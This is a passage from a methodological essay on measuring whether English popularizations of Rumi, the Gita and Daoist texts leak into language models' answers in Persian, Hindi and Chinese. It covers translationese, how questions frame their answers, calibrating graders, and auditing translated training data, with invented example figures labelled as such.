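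Another approach is to have experts mark the unnatural stretches of a text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Literalism*, had three expert translators do this for models' translations of news, scientific writing, encyclopedia entries and online comments. On average, 45 percent of the English-to-Chinese translations had translationese in more than a fifth of the text. The marks correlated with perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds each token given the ones before it:

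perplexity = exp[ −(1/*N*) Σ log P(token *i* | earlier tokens) ]

The model's Chinese version of "Cats suffer night blindness" used *zaoshou* for "suffer", though people don't normally use that word for diseases. The sentence had a perplexity of 335, which fell to 154 after the word was corrected to *huanshang*. Perplexity would be a poor measure for classical commentary, though, because a language model may also assign a low probability to Jami's fifteenth-century Persian.

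None of these three studies measured answers in Persian or Hindi, and the models are now old. Automatic scores also cannot replace native readers. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) tested models on Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people type it. Automatic measures scored the models' answers highly, but native speakers disagreed.

### Questions that bring their own framing

A tester who writes her questions in English and has them translated might ask in Persian what Mowlana (Rumi) teaches about *eshq be khod*, love of oneself. This wording implies that he teaches self-love and probably recommends it. The commentary tradition more often treats the self as an obstacle, and Foruzanfar interprets the reed as Rumi emptied of self. A native Persian writer who started from the poems would be more likely to ask about the *nafs*, the lower self that a Sufi has to discipline, or about *khodbini*,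 literally "self-seeing", which means conceit.

A helpful model may answer the question about self-love with advice on accepting yourself. Because the tester put the popular framing in the question, its appearance in the answer is weak evidence of what the model would have offered unprompted. The same problem affects a Hindi question about how *Gita* 2.47 helps us succeed, which assumes Chinmayananda's promise of success, and a Chinese question about how *wu wei* improves performance, which relies on Mitchell's example of the athlete.

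Back-translation doesn't catch an English assumption carried into a Persian question. If a second translator puts the question back into English, it becomes "What does Rumi teach about self-love?" again and passes the check. Back-translation detects changes in meaning, but both translators preserved the assumption that Rumi teaches something about self-love. A skilled translator may also turn stiff Persian into smooth English, which hides the fact that the Persian sounded translated.

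Translating a question back into English and comparing it with the original does find gross errors. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, examined 228 questions from the Chinese version of MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions. Two were entirely different from their English counterparts, and their back-translations shared almost no wording with the English. The researchers also warn that the translation back into English adds errors, especially with culturally specific content.

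Valentini and colleagues avoided translated wording in their German and Spanish prompts by asking native speakers to memorise the task, then describe it in their own words. This method would make the question about self-love sound natural without changing its topic. For a leakage test, the native writer should get only the passage and the type of question to ask, such as what the passage means or how it applies to a family quarrel. The paired prompts described earlier start from a question written this way.

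Iranians who have read popular spiritual books ask about self-love, so the tester could include some questions like this and report them separately. Suppose the popular framing appears in 15 percent of answers to neutral questions and 60 percent of answers to questions that assume it, whether the wording is natural or stiff. The assumption would then account for the whole 45-point difference. Graders could also record whether an answer challenges the assumption, which would suggest that the model has learned the commentators' view.

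### Do translated questions change the results?

*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) mainly tested whether models could decide if one sentence follows from another. Models relied heavily on words that the two sentences shared, but translators had handled each sentence separately, so a word shared in English might become two different words. The researchers trained models on English text that they had machine-translated into Spanish or Finnish and back. This raised average accuracy by up to 4.6 points on translated tests, but brought no clear gain on a new test written by native Spanish speakers. Some of the apparent progress across languages therefore came from models getting better at handling translated text.

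*MultiLoKo* (2025) compared locally written questions with questions translated from English. Some models' scores differed by up to 22 points between the two in some languages, although the models' ranking stayed the same. A leakage test estimates a rate, so an error of that size would matter even if it affected every model equally.

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared a machine-translated MMLU with native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Agreement in how the tests ranked 29 models, where 1 means identical rankings, was as high as 0.89 for native tests that overlap with the international school curriculum, but only 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events. The Swedish questions were also the only open-ended ones, which may explain part of the difference. Questions about what Foruzanfar thought of the reed are also local and open-ended,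 so a translated test is likely to be a poor guide to how well models answer them.

In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), by contrast, models did no worse on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones. But both versions were translations, so any assumption in the source question would have been in both.

Lin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of wording by having a DeepSeek model rewrite 119 of the translated Chinese questions in more natural Chinese, with instructions to keep their content. The main results come from five models that answered both versions, including the DeepSeek model. Accuracy was 2.5 points higher on the rewritten questions on average, with an interval that includes zero. It rose by 10.3 points on questions the researchers had chosen as likely to contain traces of translation, and fell by 1.5 points on those they had chosen as unlikely to.

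That contrast is weaker than it looks because of how the researchers chose the questions. For the first group, they picked questions that three of the models had answered correctly in English but at least one of the three had failed in Chinese, which left more room for improvement. The same three models had answered the second group correctly in both languages, so their scores on it couldn't rise. The average effect is small either way, which suggests that the assumptions in a translated question are a bigger problem for a leakage test than stiff wording.

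Even an accurate translation can change a model's answer. *PerCul* (2025) translated Persian stories about everyday culture into English. In 54 percent of the cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in Persian but wrong in English, the translation was accurate. A model may therefore draw on different knowledge when it answers a Persian question in English translation.

### Stiff answers are not leaked answers

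Wording and framing can combine in four ways. The table applies them to Persian answers about the quatrain of the desert plain.

| | Native framing | English popular framing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural wording | A fluent account of the knower who lays down his head on the plain. No sign of leakage. | A fluent invitation to meet without judging each other. A likely case of leakage. |
| Translated-sounding wording | The same account in stiff Persian. Bad style, but no sign of leakage. | The same invitation in stiff Persian. A likely case of leakage because of what it says, not how. |

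Stiff wording shouldn't count as evidence of leakage, even slightly. It suggests that the model relied on English, but it doesn't show which English text. A model that learned everything from Nicholson's notes might sound just as translated as one that learned from Barks, and following Nicholson isn't leakage.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a model whose Persian answers were mostly direct translations of its English ones. If such a model's English answer about the quatrain were careful and scholarly, its Persian answer would be too, even if it sounded foreign.

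The tester can also calculate how much evidence translated-sounding wording provides. If 60 percent of answers with Barks's framing sound translated, and so do 55 percent of answers with a commentator's framing (invented figures), the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the wording barely helps to tell the two framings apart. The exception is a literal translation of a popular phrase. If an answer coins an awkward Persian pair for Barks's "wrongdoing and rightdoing", the phrase is good evidence, but only because its content comes from Barks, and it already counts as a marker.

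Guo and colleagues' results support treating unnatural wording and content carried over from English as separate problems. Alibaba's Qwen2 scored 80 percent on a test of knowledge in Chinese, compared with 55 percent for Llama 3.1, but the sentence structure of its Chinese was about twice as far from native writers' as Llama's was. When the researchers trained both models to prefer natural Chinese, the models' wording generally improved and their knowledge scores barely changed. A developer could probably make a model's Persian sound less like English in the same way and leave Barks's reading of Rumi intact.

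### Translated commentary in the answer key

The answer key can also contain translated-sounding language. For example, Iranian readers can get Gölpınarlı's Turkish commentary on the *Masnavi* in Persian translation. Its framing belongs to the tradition even where its wording sounds foreign, so the key should list its readings as native and note the translation. A tester who excluded every commentary that sounded translated would lose native readings, and might then count answers that follow them as leakage.

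The opposite mistake is to build the key from translations without checking the originals. If an English translator of Ramanuja chose a word that suggests modern self-improvement, translating the English into Hindi would make the idea look native.

Translated-sounding language especially distorts multiple-choice questions. If the native option is a stiff Hindi translation of an English translation of Shankara, and the popular option comes from a fluent Hindi self-help book, a model may choose the popular option because it reads better. One native writer should therefore write all the options, after an expert has confirmed each interpretation in the original.

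### Calibrating the graders

Testers can adapt the planted passages described earlier to find out whether style affects their graders. One set could be 50 short passages of native commentary, each in two versions, one put into plain modern Persian by a native writer and one machine-translated into English and back. A second set could be 50 passages of English popular text, also in two versions, one translated literally and one rewritten in idiomatic Persian by a native writer. Each grader sees only one version of a passage.

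Guo and colleagues also used back-translation to make Chinese text sound less natural. They discarded pairs of original and back-translated text with too little wording in common, since the meaning might have changed, and those with too much, since the style hadn't changed. Classical material needs a stricter check, because one mistranslated word such as *kufr* can change the framing. An expert who isn't one of the graders should read every translated version.

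Another native reader should rate how natural the passages sound. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) has a suitable scale, from 1 (extremely awkward) to 7 (indistinguishable from original writing). If the two versions of a passage get the same rating, the passage can't show how style affects the grades.

The table gives invented results, as the percentage of passages in which graders report a popular framing.

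| | Natural wording | Translated-sounding wording |
|---|---|---|
| Native commentary | 4% | 16% |
| English popular text | 84% | 92% |

Stiff wording alone raises the rate at which graders report the popular framing by 12 points for native commentary and 8 points for popular text. Suppose there is no leakage, and the popular framing appears in 10 percent of the Persian answers about each of two poets, Rumi and Sana'i. Suppose also that 80 percent of the Rumi answers sound translated, compared with 20 percent of the Sana'i answers, perhaps because the model learned more about Rumi from English scholarship. The graders would then report the popular framing in about 21 percent of the Rumi answers and 14 percent of the Sana'i answers. Style would account for the entire seven-point gap, even though it would look like leakage.

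If equal shares of the answers about each poet sounded translated, the error would be the same for both poets and the gap would disappear. Comparisons between English and Persian answers are more vulnerable to this error, because the English answers are unlikely to sound translated from English. The tester can correct for style by estimating the graders' error rates separately for natural and stiff answers, or by having a native writer rewrite a sample of answers in idiomatic Persian and then regrading them.

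People need to check rewritten questions. In Lin and colleagues' study, a language model approved all 119 rewrites, but when two people checked 50 of them, the first rejected one and the second rejected four. One rewrite had left out a list of statements that the question depended on.

LLM judges need their own calibration, because their preference may go the other way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, had judges choose between human-written text and a back-translated version. Each judge saw the pair in both orders, and the researchers kept only consistent choices:

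bias = choices of the translated version ÷ all consistent choices

GPT-4o showed little of this bias in languages with plenty of digital text, including Hindi and Chinese, and much more in languages with little. The researchers didn't test Persian or Sanskrit. A judge can score above zero and still prefer human text overall. One judge that the researchers trained as a baseline scored 0.247, so it chose the human text about three times out of four.

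Some of the test pairs have the same meaning in different styles, and others contain a factual error in one version. A leakage test could use the same design but vary the framing instead of the facts. In one pair, both passages would say that the reed laments the soul's distance from God, one in natural Persian and one in stiff Persian. In the other, the stiff passage would keep that reading, and the natural one would give the popular framing, that all language is a longing for home. A judge that reports the popular framing in either stiff passage is responding to style.

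## What if the Persian, Hindi or Chinese web text was itself translated from English?

An Iranian website might translate Barks's English lines about the field into Persian, attribute them to Mowlana, and add a paragraph on not judging other people. A model trained on that page could repeat its framing to a reader in Shiraz, and it would be following a Persian source.

The same Persian answer can therefore come from leakage or from re-import. In leakage, the model learns Barks's framing from English pages and carries it over into its Persian answers. In re-import, a person or a program has already translated the framing into Persian, and the model learns it from the Persian page. Re-import doesn't count as leakage, because removing English popular text from the training data wouldn't remove the Persian translations. Paired prompts can't separate the two, so re-import could account for some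 or all of the 30-point gap within Persian in the worked example with Rumi and Sana'i.

### Why the difference matters

To reduce leakage, a developer can add Persian commentary to the training data, or more Persian examples to the later training, so that the model learns a native reading. Removing translated Persian pages would do little about leakage. But if the framing comes from re-import, those pages are the problem, and training the model to rely more on Persian text could make things worse. There is also less reason to object to re-import, since an Iranian who looked up the quatrain on the Persian web might well find the same reading.

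The answers alone can't show whether the model translated the English itself or copied a translation from a website, because both can produce the same sentence. Even an awkward Persian phrase for "wrongdoing and rightdoing" could come from either. A developer could find out by training four small models on data that differs only in its texts about Rumi. The table uses invented numbers to show how often each model's Persian answers might use the popular framing.

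| | With translated Persian pages | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| With English popular text | 40% | 32% |
| Without English popular text | 24% | 10% |

Leaving out only the English text lowers the rate by 16 points, which is the leakage. Leaving out only the translated pages lowers it by 8. Leaving out both lowers it by 30, 6 more than the two effects combined, because in some answers either source alone is enough to introduce the popularization, so removing just one doesn't fix them.

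Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, so they have to look at the pages.

### How much of the web is machine-translated?

The best-known figure comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024), which used web crawls from December 2017 to February 2020 to group sentences in 90 languages that were translations of each other. Of the 6.4 billion sentences in these groups, 57.1 percent belonged to groups covering three or more languages. That isn't the machine-translated share of the web, because the groups exclude sentences with no translation. Only 9.4 percent of English sentences and 17.5 percent of French sentences had one. The matching also doesn't show which version came first.

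The evidence that machines did the translating is indirect. Translations of sentences that appeared in many languages scored worse on an automatic measure of quality. From English into Chinese, the score was 74.8 for sentences found in only two languages and 66.1 for those found in eight or more. These mass translations were most common in languages with little web text.

For Rumi, the choice of what to translate matters more. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5 percent of the English sentences in the two-language groups and 40.1 percent in groups of eight or more languages. When the researchers searched for a sample of these sentences from the larger groups, most came from low-effort articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy. Somebody had apparently written the articles in English to earn advertising money, then had them translated in bulk. An inspirational line credited to Rumi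 would fit easily in such an article, though Thompson and colleagues didn't look for any.

These crawls predate ChatGPT, and poor quality is a less useful sign of machine translation now that models translate more fluently. More recently, *MameLoshnLM* (2026) audited the Yiddish part of mC4, a public training set that also went into CulturaX. At least 29.8 percent of the documents appeared to be machine-translated, and another 21.9 percent were Hebrew pages that software had mistaken for Yiddish. The machine-translated share is probably much lower for Persian or Chinese, since both have a great deal of native writing online, but nobody appears to have published a figure.

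Nobody seems to have counted the translated Wikipedia articles on the three classics either. A count would be easy to start because Wikipedia's translation tool tags an article's edit history, but editors who translate without the tool may leave no trace.

### Translations that developers make themselves

Developers have deliberately added a lot of translated text to Hindi and Sanskrit training data. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024) describes Sangraha, a training collection from AI4Bharat, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. AI4Bharat machine-translated all of English Wikimedia (Wikipedia and its sister projects) into 14 Indian languages. The table gives the collection's contents in millions of tokens.

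| Source | Hindi | Sanskrit |
|---|---|---|
| Websites that volunteers had checked | 9,312.5 | 54.3 |
| Scanned books and other documents | 2,435.7 | 1,274.6 |
| Transcribed speech | 869.0 | – |
| Filtered text from older web collections | 12,348.3 | 9.8 |
| Machine-translated English Wikimedia | 9,578.7 | 13,553.5 |

Machine translation makes up about 28 percent of Sangraha's Hindi text and 91 percent of its Sanskrit. These figures include a second copy of the translated text in Roman letters. Without that copy the shares would be lower, but the Sanskrit share would still be well over half. The volunteers kept clearly machine-translated websites out of one part of Sangraha, but another part adds far more machine-translated text.

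In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), NVIDIA and AI4Bharat describe a collection, released this month, that consists entirely of translated text. It has about 2.8 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, including 149.3 billion in Hindi (not counting Hindi in Roman letters) and 22.8 billion in Sanskrit. FineWeb2, a large public collection of web text, has 11.17 billion words of Hindi. Even if each of those words counts as three tokens, the translated Hindi is more than four times as large.

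About two-fifths of the English source documents were to come from questions and answers synthesized from web pages. A popular reading of the *Gita* could therefore pass from a self-help page into a generated English question and answer, then into machine-translated Hindi, and then into a new model's training data. Gemma 4 both translated the text and judged the translations for the twelve larger languages, including Hindi. It compared each translation with its English source, so a faithful translation of a poor explanation would pass.

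Developers have good reasons to train models on translated text. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) cites earlier work on Arabic and Indian languages in which models trained on machine-translated text performed about as well as models trained on native text. In NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's own experiments, adding translated text to natural text improved knowledge and reasoning. But these results depend on the tests used. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents translations into 36 languages, found that models trained on native text did better on Norwegian tasks about idioms and local knowledge, while models trained on translated text could do better on tests adapted from English. A developer who relied on tests adapted from English might never notice that translated text had made answers about Ramanuja worse.

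Text translated from English isn't necessarily a popularization. English Wikipedia's article on the *Gita* discusses Shankara and Ramanuja, and a Sanskrit translation of it could teach a model something about both. It is unknown how many of these documents contain a popular reading, but every record in the new collection has an identifier for its English source, so it should be possible to find out. A tester could search the English documents for Chinmayananda's promise of success, then look up the Hindi translations. She could also train small models with the English documents, the Hindi translations, both or neither, as in the four-model example.

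### Two cases of re-import by people

Elif Shafak's novel *The Forty Rules of Love* attributes forty rules about God and love to Shams of Tabriz, Rumi's teacher and companion. Shafak wrote it in English, but a Turkish version came out first, in 2009. Arsalan Fasihi's Persian translation became a bestseller in Iran. Its Persian title, *Mellat-e eshq* ("the creed of love"), is a phrase from the *Masnavi*.

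Shafak's page about *The Forty Rules of Love* presents the book as a novel, but some readers believe the rules are historical. In the Osho News article *Sham’s rules of love*, Shanti recommends 13 of them as a text by the thirteenth-century Shams. The publisher, Penguin Random House, doesn't discourage this reading when it describes the rules as lessons that offer insight into an ancient philosophy.

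It is hard to confirm that Shafak invented the rules, as critics often assume she did. In *Analysis and study of the re-creation of the narrative of Shams*, a Persian article from the University of Tabriz, Piri, Farshbafian and colleagues (2026) state that she took them from the teachings and text of the *Maqalat*, the record of Shams's talks. However, the couplets they quote after this claim are from the *Masnavi*, not the *Maqalat*. The article is therefore a Persian source that traces the rules to Shams, but it doesn't settle where any particular rule came from.

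Somebody would have to compare all forty rules with the *Maqalat* and note which have a matching passage, which share only an idea and which have neither. The first rule, that how we see God reflects how we see ourselves, would be a good place to start. The *Maqalat* is hard to search, though. According to the Iranian scholar Mahdi Salari-Nasab, other people wrote down what Shams said, his remarks are often so terse that they are obscure, and the surviving manuscripts are in great disorder. Until someone makes the comparison, a Persian answer that credits Shams with one of the rules can be counted only as a likely case of re-import.

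The novel's framing is easier to trace. In Aflaki's fourteenth-century account, when a famous sheikh asks to become Shams's disciple, Shams tells him to drink wine with him in the middle of the Baghdad market and sends him away when he can't. In the novel, a naive red-haired youth fails a similar test because he worries about his family and neighbours. Piri and colleagues argue that the old story is about the self's annihilation in God, while Shafak's is about ignoring other people's judgments to find your authentic self. If the idea of finding your authentic self is rare in native commentary, it could be a marker for questions about Shams.

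Gandhi's case is better documented but proves less than it seems to. By his own account, he had not read the *Gita* in Sanskrit or Gujarati when two Theosophist brothers asked him to read Arnold's English translation with them. He therefore came to the poem through English, and later brought it to millions of Gujarati and Hindi readers. In the preface to his own translation, he recalls thinking from the first that the battle stood for a struggle in the human heart.

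The inner battle need not have come from English. Arnold's verse keeps the armies and the war. Theosophists of the time liked allegory, so Gandhi could have picked up the idea from his friends, or arrived at it himself, as the allegorists whom Abhinavagupta mentions did nine centuries earlier.

### When does a re-imported reading become native?

Someone could argue that a reading belongs to a tradition once people in that tradition use it. Gandhi's reading of the *Gita*'s war as an inner battle has been part of Indian argument about the text for about a century, and a Hindi answer that left it out would be a poor guide to what Hindi readers think. Iranian scholars already write about Shafak's novel *The Forty Rules of Love* as a serious treatment of Sufism. Piri and colleagues report that Mohammadi Achachelooei (2025) finds its Sufi outlook close to Rumi's own Islamic one. A tester would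 need a strong argument to tell Iranians that a book they love isn't part of their tradition.

The opposing argument is that use is too easy a test of whether a text is native. A machine translation of Barks would count as native as soon as an Iranian shared it, and the easier translation became, the faster English popular readings would turn into Persian tradition. People who share such a page may also not know that an American wrote the lines, so sharing it hardly shows that they think he understood Rumi. *El auge de la novela sufí mediante Las cuarenta reglas del amor* (2022) also mentions accusations that Shafak trivializes Sufism and misrepresents facts.

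The second argument seems stronger, but only up to a point. A reasonable test is whether someone within the tradition has defended the reading from the original text and others have answered. Gandhi's reading passes, because he argued for it verse by verse and his opponents replied. A paragraph about not judging people, placed beneath a translated poem, doesn't pass. Quotations are different, because a line Shams never spoke is still misattributed however widely it is used. The answer key can therefore accept a re-imported reading as native and still count the quotation that came with it as false.

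Some readings will remain borderline. The tester should calculate her results once with them counted as native and once without.

### Auditing the pages

The tester can estimate how much re-import contributes by sampling Persian pages that explain the passage she asks about. One possible source is the Persian part of CulturaX, a dataset that Waight and colleagues used for Chinese. She labels each page as native, human-translated or machine-translated, then counts how many pages in each class contain the marker.

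The sorting should rely more on evidence of origin than on style. A page may name its translator or contain code from a translation plug-in, or its sentences may match an English page in order. Finding the same article in eight other languages is another good sign of translation. Two people should sort each page with the marker hidden, because anyone who sees Barks's field in a Persian text will suspect a translation. If an Iranian blogger has written her own paragraphs around a translated poem, they should classify the paragraphs and the poem separately.

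Suppose that 400 pages give these results, all invented.

| Class | Pages | Pages with the marker | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 280 | 14 | 5% |
| Human-translated | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| Machine-translated | 70 | 16 | 23% |
| All | 400 | 48 | 12% |

The marker appears in 40 percent of the model's Persian answers, 5 percent of native Persian pages and 12 percent of all Persian pages. If the model only matched the rate in its Persian text, the marker would appear in 12 percent of its answers. Translated pages would therefore account for 7 of the 35 points between the model and the native pages, or about 4 to 10 points allowing for sampling error. The other 28 points need another explanation, and leakage is the obvious candidate.

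But a model can use a common reading far more often than its share of the pages would suggest. In the earlier formula for how decisive a model is, let each reading's score be the logarithm of its share of pages. Setting *α* to 1 then reproduces those shares, and a higher *α* exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose Barks's framing is on 12 percent of the pages, and eleven native readings are on 8 percent each. With *α* at 2, the model would use Barks's framing 17 percent of the time, and with *α* at 5, 41 percent. Re-import could then explain the whole result without any leakage.

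This works only because the commentators in the example are so divided. If one native reading appeared on 30 percent of the pages and ten others on about 6 percent each, an *α* of 5 would cut Barks's share to about 1 percent. The tester should therefore record every reading on the pages, not just the marker.

### Errors in the audit

Both people and software make mistakes when they separate translated pages from native ones. If a detector catches 80 percent of the translated pages and wrongly flags 10 percent of the native ones, some translated pages are counted as native. The apparent native rate rises from 5 to 7 percent, and the contribution of translated pages seems to fall from 7 points to 5. This assumes the mistakes are unrelated to the marker. If every page with the marker were wrongly moved out of the native class, the native rate would be zero, and translated pages would seem to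 explain all 12 points.

Page counts also don't show how much weight each page gets in training, because developers discard some pages and often repeat books and Wikipedia articles, as Thompson and colleagues point out. If a developer's data contained each of the 50 human-translated texts five times, the marker would be in 20 percent of the Persian text instead of 12, and translated text would account for 15 percentage points instead of 7.

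For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows these weights, or whether the company added translations that never appeared on the web. This is also true of some Indian models. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* lists three: Sarvam-1, Param-1 and Param-2. Their developers report at least 2 trillion Indian-language tokens for each model but haven't released the data.

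The tester can partly avoid this problem by choosing markers that are common in English but absent from the Persian sample. If none of 400 Persian pages has a marker, its true rate there could still be almost 1 percent, but a model that uses it in 20 percent of its Persian answers probably learned it from English. But if a Persian translator of Barks misread a word and the model repeats the mistake, the model almost certainly learned the line from the Persian translation.

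### Older pages and printed commentary

Pages written before free machine translation was available give another estimate of the native rate. The cutoff date depends on the language. Google Translate added Hindi in 2008, Persian in 2009 and Sanskrit only in 2022. If Barks's marker appeared on 4 percent of Persian pages from before 2009 and 12 percent of later ones (both figures invented), machine translation might not be the cause. Shafak's novel also first came out in 2009, and Iranians were reading more foreign spiritual books in translation anyway. Old websites also disappear, so the tester should use dated copies from a web archive.

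Printed books go back further. A Persian commentary printed before 1976, when Bly gave Barks the translations, can't have drawn on Barks, so any marker it contains did not originate with him. Later books that exist only in print also help, because a model is unlikely to have learned from them. If an answer gives a reading found only in such a book, the model may have produced it independently, or the company may have scanned the book.

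Scanned text is common enough that the tester has to check for it. Sangraha has more than 23 times as much Sanskrit from scanned documents as from checked websites, so if a model is trained on Sangraha, most of the native Sanskrit in its training data may be old printed commentary.

Print can also reveal re-import that the page audit misses. If an Iranian reads Barks in English and then explains Rumi in Persian on a web page, any sorter would classify the page as native. If the marker is on 5 percent of native web pages but in only 1 percent of printed works on the same passage, writers like her may account for some of the difference. But scholars write a larger share of printed works than of web pages, so printed sermons, magazines and school guides are a fairer comparison.
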